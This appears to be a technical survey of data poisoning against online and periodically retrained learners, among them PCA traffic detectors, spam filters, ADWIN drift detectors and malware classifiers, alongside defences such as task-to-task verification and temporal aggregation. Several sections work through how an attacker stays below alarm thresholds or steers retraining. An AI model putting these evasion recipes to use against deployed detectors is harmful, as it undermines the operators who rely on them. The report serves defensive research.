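The main attack was greedy, planning only one update ahead. The attacker first used simulations on past data to tune how much weight to give the next model's error. On a linear learner, the greedy attack chose nearly the same label changes as an attack that knew the entire future stream, and its total cost was only slightly higher. The full-knowledge attack was too hard to compute for a neural network, so the comparison covers only simple learners. For these learners, keeping the future stream secret gives little protection.

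The analysis also includes a result on batch size. If the attacker applies the same fraction a to every label in a batch of P samples, the average learner settles at

d = 1/(1 + C·P/(P + 2)).

At C = 1, this gives 0.75 for single samples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches (own arithmetic). Updating on one sample at a time looks more exposed here because the attacker can choose the best change for each sample, while in a batch he has to choose a change that works on average. Margiotta and colleagues show that if he tailors the change to each sample within a batch, d is 1/(1 + C/3) for every batch size, the same as for single samples.

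Each batch in this model contributes to only one gradient step, whereas a sliding window reuses each sample in many refits, so this is not evidence that a sliding window is safer. The formulas, which hold for small steps, also do not include the step size. Step size affects how fast the learner reaches d but not where it ends up, just as memory length does not affect the ceiling for the traffic detector.

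Margiotta and colleagues also let the attacker alter only a share ρ of each batch. For large batches, this gives d = 1/(1 + C/ρ). With ρ = 10% and C = 0.01, the learner ends up 91% of the way to the target. This is compatible with Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of 0.11 radii for a 10% share because Margiotta and colleagues' theory sets no limit on how far a label can move, and the attacker here has to overshoot the target about ninefold. If no label may go past the target, d cannot exceed ρ, or 10% (own arithmetic).

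#### Harmless-looking updates before a sudden loss

A greedy attack usually lowers accuracy step by step, so an operator who monitors accuracy has time to stop training. Pang, Yang and colleagues designed an attack that delays most of its damage until a single update (*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, 2021).

When the learner takes a gradient step of size β on a new batch, the loss on other data changes by about −β(g·h), where g is the gradient of the loss on the batch and h is the gradient of the loss on the other data. Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so g·h is positive and the step lowers the loss. The attacker alters a series of earlier batches so that training on them hardly changes accuracy but makes g·h negative for one later batch, called the trigger batch. The step on the trigger batch then raises the loss on the other data, even if that batch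 is clean.

Pang and colleagues tested this on a neural network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. It trained in batches of 100 and reached 83.4% accuracy on clean data. The attacker then made hard-to-see changes to the pixels of incoming images. The attacker knew the model's state at every step and stopped the preparation if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80%.

A step on a clean trigger batch raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points without preparation, but lowered it from 80.9% to 76.9% after preparation. When the attacker also altered the trigger batch, changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, accuracy fell by 11 points, from 81.2% to 70.1%, compared with 2.9 points for an altered batch without preparation. In runs that varied the share of poisoned images, altering 10% of the images still lowered accuracy by 6 points.

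The fall from 82.1% to 27.7% in one step that Pang and colleagues highlight in their introduction comes from federated learning, in which many devices compute updates to a shared model and send them to a server. The attacker altered the updates directly, which gave him much more power than someone who can only supply images. The figure is therefore not a suitable estimate for a learner that computes its own updates from incoming data.

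The preparation works because the learner carries its parameters from one update to the next. It would not work against a sliding-window system that refits from scratch to a single best solution, but a system that continues from its old parameters would still be exposed (own inference). Pang and colleagues tested neither kind.

### Models refitted on recent periods

The classic experiments on periodic refitting concern network security. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied poisoning of a detector of unusual traffic across a whole network. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), covers the attacks in more detail. The data came from Abilene, a backbone network that linked 12 sites in the United States and carried 144 flows of traffic between them.

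The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic on the network's links normally varies together. Traffic variation outside those directions is the residual, and the detector raises an alarm when it is large. An attacker who plans to send harmful traffic along one route first adds extra traffic, called chaff, to that route. The chaff shifts one of the learned directions towards the route, so variation along it looks normal and the later attack leaves a smaller residual.

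In the one-period attack, all the chaff arrives within a single week of training data. In early measurements from 2008, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data. Chaff that added an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and chaff that added 10% raised it to 24%. The best method added more chaff when the route was already busy, so the attacker benefited from being able to observe its traffic.

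In the gradual attack, known as Boiling Frog, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more every week while the detector keeps retraining. In the 2008 measurements, weekly increases of only 5% gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Nelson later compared weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%, which double the amount of chaff in about 70, 35, 14 and 5 weeks (own arithmetic). The two fastest schedules greatly raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

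The gradual attack exploits a weakness of windows that does not appear in calculations for one poisoned sample. If the detector trains only on the most recent week, each week's chaff drops out at the next refit. But the detector also rejects traffic that it classifies as abnormal, so it partly determines its next training data. A model trained on mild chaff accepts slightly stronger chaff the following week, which lets the attacker build on the effect of earlier samples after they have left the window.

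The effect of poisoning also depends on the fitting method. Nelson's team built a second detector, Antidote, which fits the directions with a method less sensitive to extreme values. With 10% chaff from a one-period attack, Antidote's performance changed only slightly, while the ordinary PCA detector's fell considerably. The data and the attack were the same, so the difference came from the fitting method and the matching alarm threshold. If a comparison of two update policies also changes the fitting method, readers could easily attribute such a difference to the policy.

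Later work on industrial plants used similar retraining rules. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) considers an attacker who wants a false sensor reading, such as a wrong water level, to pass as normal. The detector retrains only on data that caused no alarm, so the attacker has to introduce the change in small steps. If he doesn't know when retraining takes place, he also has to inject his samples several times. He wouldn't face this uncertainty about timing with a learner that updates on every sample.

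*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes a detector that blends part of its old training data with new data at each retraining. For simplicity, the experiments retrained the detector after every poisoning step and added the new poison to the training set. This resembles a training set that only grows more than it resembles a sliding window, so old poison never expires and the poison's share of the data can keep increasing with each retraining.

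#### Spam filters

Nelson's availability attack on the spam filter SpamBayes showed that a small share of poisoned data can do disproportionate harm. SpamBayes learns from the user's past email which words are typical of spam. The attacker sends messages that contain a large part of the dictionary, and the filter trains on them as spam. It then counts ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate email.

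The filter started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, made it unusable. The attacker did not need to know which words the user's contacts preferred, because word lists from a spelling checker or public discussion groups also worked.

The share can be so small because most words are rare. SpamBayes scores a word by how common it is in spam compared with legitimate email. Suppose a word appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam. After 101 attack messages that all include the word, it appears in 2% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate email. On a scale from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam), its raw score rises from 0 to 0.83 (own arithmetic). The attack raises the scores of thousands of words at once.

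In another attack, the attacker got messages into the training set as legitimate email so that the filter would let his later spam through. Nelson was surprised to find that the filter also let through more ordinary spam from other senders.

These results apply to a given training set, whether or not the filter would later drop the messages. With a sliding window, the dictionary attack would stop having an effect once the attack messages had left the window. If the attacker kept supplying 1% of the email, the raw scores would settle at about the same values for any window length, as the traffic detector's centre does (own inference).

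#### Biometric logins

A biometric login system compares a new sample, such as a face image, with a stored template. To follow a user's changing appearance, it can replace the template with the newest accepted sample (strict replacement), or keep several recent samples and compare with their average (a sliding window).

The traffic detector's model can illustrate the difference for face recognition. Suppose an impostor's face lies two acceptance radii outside the boundary, he knows the template and can present any intermediate image, and the real user does not log in. If each accepted image replaces the template, he needs two images to move it far enough for the system to accept his own face. If the template is the average of the last ten samples, he needs 13 (this report's calculation). In both cases the system would then reject the real user, so an impostor who wants to stay hidden would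 need a target closer to the user.

Such calculations don't replace tests on real faces or gaits, where an impostor can't produce every intermediate sample. Laishram and Phoha's experiments aren't such tests either, because they use images of handwritten digits and cover only periodic retraining.

### A 2026 test on connected devices

In the most recent of these experiments, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026, *Online AutoML*) poisoned five learners that process network traffic from connected devices, such as household appliances. AutoML is software that automates steps such as selecting inputs and choosing a learner. All five learners are decision trees or groups of trees that update as data arrive.

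In one attack, they replaced the labels of 40% or 100% of the training samples with wrong ones. The accuracy of each learner without any defence was:

| Learner | No poison | 40% of labels wrong | 100% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
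| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |

The two Hoeffding trees seem resistant to 40% poison, possibly because they learned little except which label was more common. Their accuracy, precision and F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) exactly match those of a classifier that always predicts a class making up 94.2% of the test data. If the training data has two classes in these proportions, reversing 40% of the labels leaves the common class with 59% of the samples, still a majority. Reversing all of them makes the rare class the majority, and a classifier that always predicts it has an accuracy of 5.8% (own arithmetic).

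The Hoeffding Tree and its adaptive version are the study's most useful pair for comparing update policies, because the first keeps accumulating statistics while the second can replace branches when the data change. If both had learned to recognise attacks, comparing them could have shown whether forgetting helps against poisoned data, but their results under false labels are identical.

The ensembles did worse at 40%, but the experiment cannot show whether their faster adaptation is the cause, because they differ from the single trees in several other ways. Nwokoye and colleagues also leave repeated runs and significance tests for future work. The results for their second attack, which added random noise of up to 10% to the inputs, are another reason for caution. Leveraging Bagging fell from 89.4% to 60.7% when 40% of the samples contained noise, but reached 94.2% when all of them did. Adaptive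 Random Forest improved from 94.2% to 98.1% at the 40% level.

The study also tests adversarial training, a defence that adds to each training batch a copy with the same attack applied. With this defence, Streaming Random Patches reached 90.6% when all labels were wrong but only 11.2% when none were. This is probably because reversing a wrong label restores the right one, whereas with clean data the defence adds wrong labels (own inference). The defence therefore seems to help mainly when nearly all the data is already poisoned.

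Nwokoye and colleagues also counted the alarms raised by drift detectors. One detector raised 13 alarms for the Hoeffding Tree both without poisoning and with 40% of the labels wrong, so its alarm count could not be used to detect the attack.

### Comparing the two policies across experiments

None of these experiments compares a sliding window with a most-recent-sample update on the same learner, data and attack. The experiments differ in update policy and in almost everything else, as the table shows.

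| Experiment | Data behind each update | What the attacker changed | Damage measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | One sample | A limited number of samples in a known stream | Errors of the final model or of all models |
| Margiotta and colleagues | One batch | Labels, in most tests all of them | Long-run distance from the truth, and accuracy |
| Pang and colleagues, online tests | One batch of 100 | Pixels in 10% to 100% of the images | Accuracy lost in one step |
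| Nelson, network detector | Traffic from a training week | Extra traffic on one route | Share of later attacks missed |
| Nelson, spam filter | A stored set of email | About 1% of messages | Legitimate email blocked |
| Nwokoye and colleagues | Newly arrived samples | Labels or inputs of 40% or 100% of samples | Accuracy and drift alarms |

The spam and image results don't show that either refitted models or single-step learners are more fragile, because the attacks relied on different conditions. The spam attack succeeded with only 1% poison by exploiting the rarity of most words. The 11-point loss after one update in the image experiment required an attacker who could see the model's parameters and alter a long series of batches.

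Comparisons within one study are more informative. Wang and Chaudhuri come closest to isolating the effect of the policy, because they kept the type of learner and the data the same and changed only the step-size schedule. They also re-optimised the attacker's samples for each schedule, which is the right way to measure the worst case, since poison designed for one schedule might be badly placed for another. But all their schedules are for a learner that updates on the newest sample, so the study doesn't compare this policy with a sliding window.

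The experiments also measure damage only at the end of a stream, during continued poisoning or just after the decisive update. A window's main advantage is that old samples eventually leave it. Experiments can show this advantage only if they continue with clean data after the attack stops and measure how long recovery takes.

A direct comparison of the two policies could train the same linear classifier on the same drifting stream. The sliding-window version would refit on the last n samples, and the most-recent-sample version would take one gradient step on each new sample, with a step size chosen so that both follow the drift equally well on clean data. The attacker would have the same number of poisoned samples against each version and could choose their content and timing to suit it. The experimenter would record each version's largest error and the number of clean samples it needed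 to recover.

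## Telling drift from an attack

An online learner has to follow lasting changes in its data, but an attacker can produce lasting changes too. The gradual attacks on retrained network detectors did this by adding a little more false traffic each week. The samples alone may not be enough to distinguish drift from an attack.

Suppose a fifth of the web server's requests start to arrive at a distance Δ from the rest. If they come from a new group of visitors, the centre of honest traffic has moved by 0.2Δ and the traffic detector should follow it, but if an attacker sends them, that centre hasn't moved and the detector should stay where it is. The detector receives the same requests in both cases, so it computes the same centre. Following the change fully gives an error of 0.2Δ under attack, and ignoring the new requests gives the same error under drift. Moving halfway gives an error of 0.1Δ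 in either case, and no rule can guarantee a smaller one (own derivation).

This holds for a sliding window, a running average and any other rule that uses only the samples. The argument assumes the attacker can imitate a plausible drift, and the attacker's share of the traffic limits how much doubt this can create. If the attacker sends 1% of the requests, the unavoidable error is only 0.005Δ.

### A limit for learners that train on the newest data

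Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study this conflict for a learner that trains only on its newest data. The data arrive in batches called tasks. At task t, the learner chooses the parameters w that minimise

(average loss of w on task t) + ½‖w − w_{t−1}‖²_H,

where w_{t−1} are its previous parameters. The second term is a penalty for moving away from them, and the matrix H sets how strong the penalty is in each direction. The learner can choose a new H for every task.

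When the model has a single parameter, each task has one sample z, and the loss is half the squared error, the solution is w_t = (z + H·w_{t−1})/(1 + H). This is a running average with step size α = 1/(1 + H), so H = 49 gives the familiar α = 0.02. The theory therefore covers the simplest most-recent-sample update.

Hu and Duan classify attacks by how the number of poisoned tasks K and the budget M for each attack grow with the total number of tasks T. M limits the expected squared size of the changes to a task's data. An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays fixed however long the stream gets. It is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly. A shifted attack moves the mean of the data, whereas a non-shifted one only adds noise that averages to zero. They obtain four results:

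| Frequency | Budget per attack | Effect on the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Convergence with a check on consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Fast convergence with a suitable choice of H |

Convergence here means the expected excess error goes to zero as the number of tasks grows. The two negative results hold even if the honest source never changes, which is easier for the learner than drift.

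The proof for shifted attacks needs only one parameter. Let the attacker add the same amount Δ to every sample, and let m be the learner's expected error. Each update gives

m_t − Δ = (1 − α_t)(m_{t−1} − Δ),

so every update brings the error closer to Δ. If the learner keeps moving enough to correct a bad starting value, its error ends up at Δ. If it moves too little for that, it keeps part of its initial error even when nobody attacks. No sequence of step sizes avoids both outcomes.

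The attacker in this proof poisons every task, leaving no honest data. If the attacker shifts only a random share ν of the samples by Δ, the expected error settles at νΔ, as it does for a sliding window.

Frequent noise prevents convergence for a different reason. Averaging T samples reduces the variance of added noise by a factor of T at most, so an error always remains if that variance grows in proportion to T. If the variance stays constant, averaging the whole stream shrinks the error toward zero. A learner with a fixed step size can't achieve this because its memory is limited. With α = 0.02, it always retains 1/99 of the added variance (own arithmetic).

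### Whether a large update is an attack or a recovery

Hu and Duan point out that a large update may come from honest data correcting a model that earlier attacks had moved. Rejecting updates that move the model unusually far therefore protects a clean model but can also keep a poisoned one from recovering. Suppose the true centre is 0 and the step size is 0.5, so each update moves the model halfway to the new sample. When the model is at 0, a poisoned sample at 10 moves it by 5. After a long run of such samples the model is near 10, and an honest sample at 0 also moves it by about 5.

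Their solution, which they call task-to-task verification, combines the two latest updates so that the older model cancels out. For a learner with one parameter, let u_t be the change from w_{t−1} to w_t. With a fixed step size, the detection score then reduces to

d_t = |u_t − (1 − α)u_{t−1}| / α = |z_t − z_{t−1}|,

which is simply the distance between the two newest samples (own derivation). In the example, two honest samples in a row move the poisoned model from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5. The updates are −5 and −2.5, and the score is 0, so the recovery no longer looks like an attack. For larger models, matrices take the place of α, and the score compares the two tasks only in directions in which both contain information.

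The system flags a score several times the average of recent scores. A high score doesn't identify which of the two tasks caused it, so the system discards both updates and restores the model from before them. This requires storing three consecutive models and some information about the curvature of their losses.

The convergence guarantee requires strong assumptions: the model is linear, every task has the same true parameters, the attacker changes only labels, and the tasks together contain enough information about every parameter. Under these assumptions, the excess error is at most proportional to K²/(εT), where ε is the accepted chance of flagging an honest task at some point in the stream.

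The guarantee also uses a penalty H that grows with every task. In the one-parameter case, the step size falls roughly as 1/t (own derivation), so the learner approximately averages the whole stream and adapts poorly to drift.

The falling step size provides much of the protection. For single samples with noise of standard deviation σ, the threshold that holds for any noise distribution is σ√(2T/ε). With 100 tasks and ε = 5%, this is about 63σ, so an attacker can shift one sample by almost that much without being flagged. The final model gives each sample a weight of about 1%, which limits the model's shift to 0.63σ. A learner with a fixed step size of 0.5 would move by 32σ as soon as the sample arrived (own arithmetic). Hu and Duan also give a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

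Real drift can also raise the score. If all samples jump to a new level and stay there, the score is high once, at the jump, and then returns to normal. A run of equally poisoned samples produces the same pattern. In both cases, the algorithm as written discards two tasks at the jump, resumes training and then accepts the new level (own inference). The check can therefore distinguish isolated poison from steady data, but not lasting poison from lasting drift.

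Hu and Duan tested the check against infrequent attacks. They divided each of two image collections, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, into 100 tasks and shifted the data of ten tasks chosen at random. For CIFAR-100, they trained a linear layer on top of an existing vision model, and for CIFAR-10, they trained a neural network from scratch. The check identified all the attacks in both cases. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check stayed close to that of a run without attacks, even though the system had discarded some honest tasks.

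The detection score rose sharply at each of the ten isolated attacks in the CIFAR-100 experiment, which accuracy alone did not clearly reveal. However, the score compares neighbouring tasks, so isolated attacks are a favourable test for it. The experiment did not include a long run of similar poisoned data.

### Information that would break the tie

If drift and an attack can produce the same stream, the operator needs information from outside the stream to tell them apart. The simplest is a small set of recent samples that the attacker could not have supplied. In the opening example, a fifth of honest requests are of the new kind if the cause is drift, and none are if it is an attack. If the operator verifies 20 honest requests chosen at random, there is only about a 1% chance under drift that all of them will be of the old kind. For a change affecting 5% of requests, the operator needs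 about 90 verified requests for the same confidence (own arithmetic).

Trusted samples have to be recent and representative to help tell drift from an attack. Requests from a company's own staff may be trustworthy, but they won't show that a new group of customers has arrived. A verified set from last year can limit how much the model changes, but it can't show whether this week's change is real.

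Hu and Duan's experiments provide some evidence of this restraining effect. They compared EWC, a standard method that keeps a model near its earlier parameters, with iCaRL, which also trains on stored samples from earlier tasks. The attacker could alter only the current task, so the stored samples were clean. iCaRL did better under infrequent shifted attacks, but much worse than the methods that penalise changes to the model under frequent attacks with bounded noise, so storing clean samples does not protect against every attack.

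Provenance, a record of where each sample came from, can also help. A real change among customers should appear in requests from many unrelated accounts, while a single attacker may have only a few. An operator could limit how much each account contributes to an update, so that 1,000 requests from one account count no more than ten from another. This limit offers less protection when accounts are easy to create. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) warn in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that poisoned samples from several sources may be harder to detect than a large group injected at once.

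The operator can also wait for outcomes. A bank that sees a new pattern of payments may later learn from complaints which payments were fraudulent. It could keep the new pattern out of its training data until then, but its model would be out of date in the meantime.

Paying experts to check samples is faster, but an attacker can exploit this too. A system with few labels often sends experts the most unusual samples because they seem the most informative. Korycki and Krawczyk note that poisoned samples can look as if they came from a new source and so attract these checks. Even if the experts identify every poisoned sample correctly, the attacker has used up time and money that the system needed to follow real drift.

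### Windows that set their own length

The windows discussed so far have a fixed length, but many systems shorten the window when the data change. An attacker who can make the data change can therefore also control how much clean data the model discards. The best-known method of this kind is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*.

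ADWIN monitors a series of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a scaled reading or the errors of a classifier. It adds each new value to a window, then compares the means of the older and newer parts for each way of splitting the window in two. If the means differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN drops the older part. Otherwise it keeps the whole window, which therefore grows while the source is stable. No one has to choose the window's length in advance.

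For an older part of n₀ samples and a newer part of n₁, with n in total, the basic version cuts when the means differ by at least

√[½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ)].

Here δ limits the chance of a false cut at any one step when the mean is constant. The threshold is high when either part is short, because a few samples give an unreliable mean. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. These bounds concern random variation, but an attacker chooses his samples deliberately. If those samples change the mean of the incoming data, the alarm is statistically correct even though honest traffic hasn't changed.

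#### How an alarm can help the attacker

Suppose the window holds 1,000 readings, the honest ones average 0.1, and an attacker has placed 50 readings of 1 among the last 100. The older 900 average 0.1 and the newest 100 average 0.55. With δ = 5%, the difference of 0.45 exceeds the threshold for this split, 0.25, so ADWIN drops the older 900. The poisoned share of the window rises from 5% to 50%, and the mean rises from 0.145 to 0.55 (own arithmetic). The attacker has sent no more readings, but ADWIN has removed most of the clean data that diluted the poisoned ones. If ADWIN tested after every reading, it would cut after about 29 readings of the mixed traffic, again leaving a window about half poisoned.

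The same cut would be right if the new readings were genuine. It also helps the system recover if the attack stops. After about 30 clean readings, the half-poisoned part differs enough from the newest data for ADWIN to drop it too, whereas a fixed window of 1,000 would still contain some of the poison after 900 clean readings (own arithmetic). ADWIN's error is therefore larger but shorter-lived than the fixed window's, which suits an attacker who needs only one intrusion accepted.

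Other drift detectors can cause a similar loss of clean data. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a common design with two levels of signal, a warning and an alarm. After a warning, the system collects recent samples and trains a new classifier on them in the background. After an alarm, the new classifier replaces the old one. If an attacker caused the warning, his samples may make up a large part of the new classifier's training data.

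The false-alarm brake on the traffic detector instead stops learning when too many alarms occur. Stopping protects the model from poison but delays its response to drift, while cutting the window speeds up the response but increases the exposure to poison. An operator can't tell from a drift alarm which reaction is right. In tests on connected devices, Nwokoye and colleagues found no clear overlap between the alarms and the samples with flipped labels, and they caution against treating observed drift as conclusive proof of poisoning.

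#### Changes that cause no alarm

An attacker may prefer to avoid the alarm, so that the system keeps treating the poisoned samples as part of a stable source. If the window holds 1,000 clean readings with a mean of 0.1, and the attacker supplies 5% of all later readings, each with a value of 1, the mean of the later readings rises to 0.145. ADWIN's threshold for the split between the clean and later readings never falls below about 0.087, however long the attack lasts, because the older part has only 1,000 readings. The difference of 0.045 is therefore too small for ADWIN to cut the window (own arithmetic). With a threshold that uses the observed variance, ADWIN can detect smaller changes, but that threshold also has a minimum.

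A gradual change can go much further before it causes an alarm. If the mean rises by 0.0001 with every reading from the start of a window of n readings, the means of the older and newer halves differ by 0.0001 × n/2. This difference reaches the threshold only when the window is about 2,100 readings long, by which time the mean has risen by 0.21. The cut then removes the older readings, which are the cleanest ones if an attacker caused the rise.

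ADWIN is slow here even for genuine drift. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula for steady drift gives a best window of about 260 readings (own calculation).

An attacker can also keep a model out of date by hiding a real change. If honest readings rise from 0.1 to 0.2 after the first 1,000, ADWIN should detect the difference after about 1,600 new readings. An attacker who supplies 10% of the new readings, all with a value of 0, lowers the mean of the new readings to 0.18. The difference of 0.08 stays below the threshold, so the old readings remain in the window (own arithmetic).

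Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that drift detectors other than ADWIN also have such blind spots. For several commonly used kinds, they found streams that change without causing an alarm. A simple example for any test based on means is a source whose readings become more spread out while their average stays the same.

According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), most drift detection methods assume that drift is independent of the classifier in use. This assumption fails under attack, because an attacker chooses changes to get past that particular classifier. The paper covers attacks on a deployed model, not poisoned training data, but dependence on the classifier could help reveal either. Changes that occur mainly where they would help an intruder are more suspicious than changes across all traffic.

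### A detector designed to resist poison

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector meant to ignore poisoned samples while still reacting to real drift. They distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts individual corrupted samples, which mainly disrupt the response to real drift. In a concept-based attack, the inserted samples form a consistent false pattern, which can cause a false alarm and is harder to dismiss as noise.

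Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs and their labels. It makes larger errors on data that differ from what it has learned. The detector tracks the trend of this error over small batches and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the next one.

Two additions limit the influence of poisoned data. One reduces the effect of extreme-loss samples during training. The other adds a noise model to the network, which can switch off inputs that appear corrupted.

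Korycki and Krawczyk compared this detector with five existing ones on six artificial and six real streams of 1 million to 9.6 million samples. All the detectors worked with the same kind of decision tree. For instance-based attacks, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the samples at random. For concept-based attacks, they injected 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 samples each. They also repeated the tests with labels for only 5% to 30% of the samples.

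They report a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness, defined as (M₀ − M)/M₀ averaged over the levels of poison, where M₀ is performance on clean data and M is performance on poisoned data. A low value is good by this definition, but they treat high values as the best. The reported numbers may instead be the share of performance that remained (own inference). The numbers are more reliable for ranking the detectors than for judging how much accuracy each one lost.

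The table gives averages over the 12 streams, calculated for this report. Higher values are better. Among the five existing detectors, WSTD had the best average rank and EDDM the worst when all samples had labels.

| Attack | Labels available | EDDM | WSTD | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False patterns | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Wrong labels | 5–30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
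| False patterns | 5–30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The new detector ranked first on every stream in all four settings. False patterns did more damage than wrong labels, although even 100 of them add up to only 25,000 samples, or 2.5% of a stream of 1 million (own arithmetic).

Tests with parts of the detector removed suggest that the gain comes from the two additions. Without them, the network scored only slightly better than the existing detectors. Reducing the effect of extreme samples helped more against wrong labels, and the noise model helped more against false patterns.

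These results don't contradict the argument that drift and poisoning can be indistinguishable. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more present as the stream continues, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. Their false patterns fit this assumption, since each lasted only 250 samples. An attacker who knows the assumption can keep up a small change for longer. The experiments also didn't include an attacker who designed samples against the new detector, so they show resistance only to fixed kinds of poison.

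### Drift detectors that select samples for inspection

In malware detection, a drift detector often looks instead for individual programs that differ from the training data, so that an analyst can inspect them and the system can retrain on them. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on two such detectors, CADE and Transcendent, each paired with a neural network that classified programs as malicious or harmless.

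The attacker needs the classifier to accept his malware as harmless and the drift detector not to select it for inspection. In most tests, an analyst could inspect 500 programs from a month's data. For the Bodmas collection of Windows programs, that was about 8% of the month's 6,212 (own arithmetic). The attacker had access to a tenth of the training programs and used them to build his own models, on which he prepared the attack.

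CADE compresses each program's features into a short list of numbers and measures its distance from the centre of each class. Transcendent uses a program's distance from the boundary between the classes to rank it by how well it fits its predicted class and how poorly it fits the other.

Yang and colleagues first tested evasion, in which the attacker makes the same change to the features of all his malware. Raising the permitted size of the change from 0.25 to 1 on a scaled range increased the share of Bodmas malware that the classifier accepted as harmless from 77.7% to 100%. But large changes could reduce the attacker's overall success against the classifier and CADE together, because they made the malware look unlike any known program and CADE was therefore more likely to select it for inspection.

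The poisoning attack added the same change to harmless programs. The system then retrained on the ones its drift detector rated as most drifted, so the detector itself selected the poisoned data. Because the labels were correct, a routine check would find nothing wrong. The retrained model could learn to associate the change with harmless software, which would help malware with the same change avoid detection.

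Adding more poisoned programs sometimes made this attack less successful. CADE has to reproduce the programs it has compressed, and Yang and colleagues argue that it runs out of room near the centre of the harmless class as poisoned programs accumulate. It then places programs with the attacker's change further out, where they look like drift. In one Bodmas test with a small version of CADE, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 increased their average distance from the centre from 1.15 to 2.33. In tests with a larger version, the distance fell slightly, so the effect depends on the detector's design.

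Against the classifier alone, the largest change succeeded every time even without poisoning, so the 100% success rate with as few as 100 poisoned Bodmas programs does not show that poisoning helped. The smallest change is a better test of poisoning's effect. With that change, 1,000 poisoned programs raised the success rate from 77.7% to 85.5% when the attacker had prepared it on a classifier like the victim's. When the attacker had prepared it on a small model of the kind CADE uses, the rate fell from 78.5% to 73.7%.

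An attacker who knows that too much poison can backfire can use less. A second detector still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to find a change that works against both models. These results don't carry over to ADWIN, which decides how much old data to keep, whereas CADE and Transcendent judge individual programs. An analyst who inspects the malware that the detector selects can supply information that the stream lacks, but only for as many programs as the analyst has time to examine.

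## Defences that use the age of the data

An attacker can make his samples look like real drift, but he usually can't make them look old, because he can't change when they reached the server. If the operator records when each sample arrived, an attack that began recently can only have affected recent data.

Arrival times are most useful when nothing limits the attacker's share of the data. Suppose the traffic detector receives 1,000 honest requests a month and trains on every request. In one month, an attacker adds 99,000 requests, each 10 units from the honest mean. This moves the centre by 9.9 if it is fitted to that month alone, and by 8.9 if it is fitted to a 12-month window that includes the attack (own arithmetic). An attacker who can send unlimited samples in a single period can therefore control the model under either policy.

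Fitting a separate centre to each of the 12 months and averaging the centres would cut the shift to 0.83, but the attacker could make up for that by sending more distant requests. The median of the 12 centres would hardly move, because 11 of them are fitted to data with no poison. Wang and Feizi apply the same idea to classifiers, using a vote instead of a median.

### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi describe an attack by its timing and set no limit on the number of poisoned samples. They divide time into periods, such as months, and define two quantities:

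earliness = last period of data collection − first poisoned period + 1

duration = last poisoned period − first poisoned period + 1.

If data collection ends in December, an attack from October to December has an earliness of three months and a duration of three months. An attack from March to May also has a duration of three months, but an earliness of ten months. The attacker may delete samples as well as add them, and a deleted sample counts as poisoned in the period it came from.

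The guarantees assume that the attacker can't set a sample's date directly. For example, a contributor to a news site may be able to submit a false headline but not change its publication date. The attacker can still choose when to send his own samples, and he can make someone else's genuine sample look newer than it is by blocking its upload and submitting it himself later.

### A vote among models of different ages

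The defence, called temporal aggregation, keeps the k most recent models. At the end of every period, the operator trains a new model on the last n periods of data and discards the oldest model. Each prediction is the label that gets the most votes from the k models, with ties settled by a fixed order of the labels.

With n = 1 and k = 24, there are 24 voting models, each trained on a different month of data. An attack that began within the last three months can have changed only the three newest models, however many samples it poisoned. In the worst case, all three vote for the correct label's strongest rival. The correct label still wins if, among the other 21 models, it leads every rival by at least three votes, or by four if the rival wins ties. If only two labels receive votes, a 13–8 split among the 21 is always enough, and 12–9 is enough if the correct label wins ties.

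For an attack with an earliness of τ, the condition is

votes for the winner ≥ votes for the rival + τ (+ 1 if the rival wins ties),

where the votes counted are those of the k − τ oldest models. Even a unanimous vote of 24 can't withstand an earliness of more than 11 months, or 12 if the winner also wins ties (own arithmetic).

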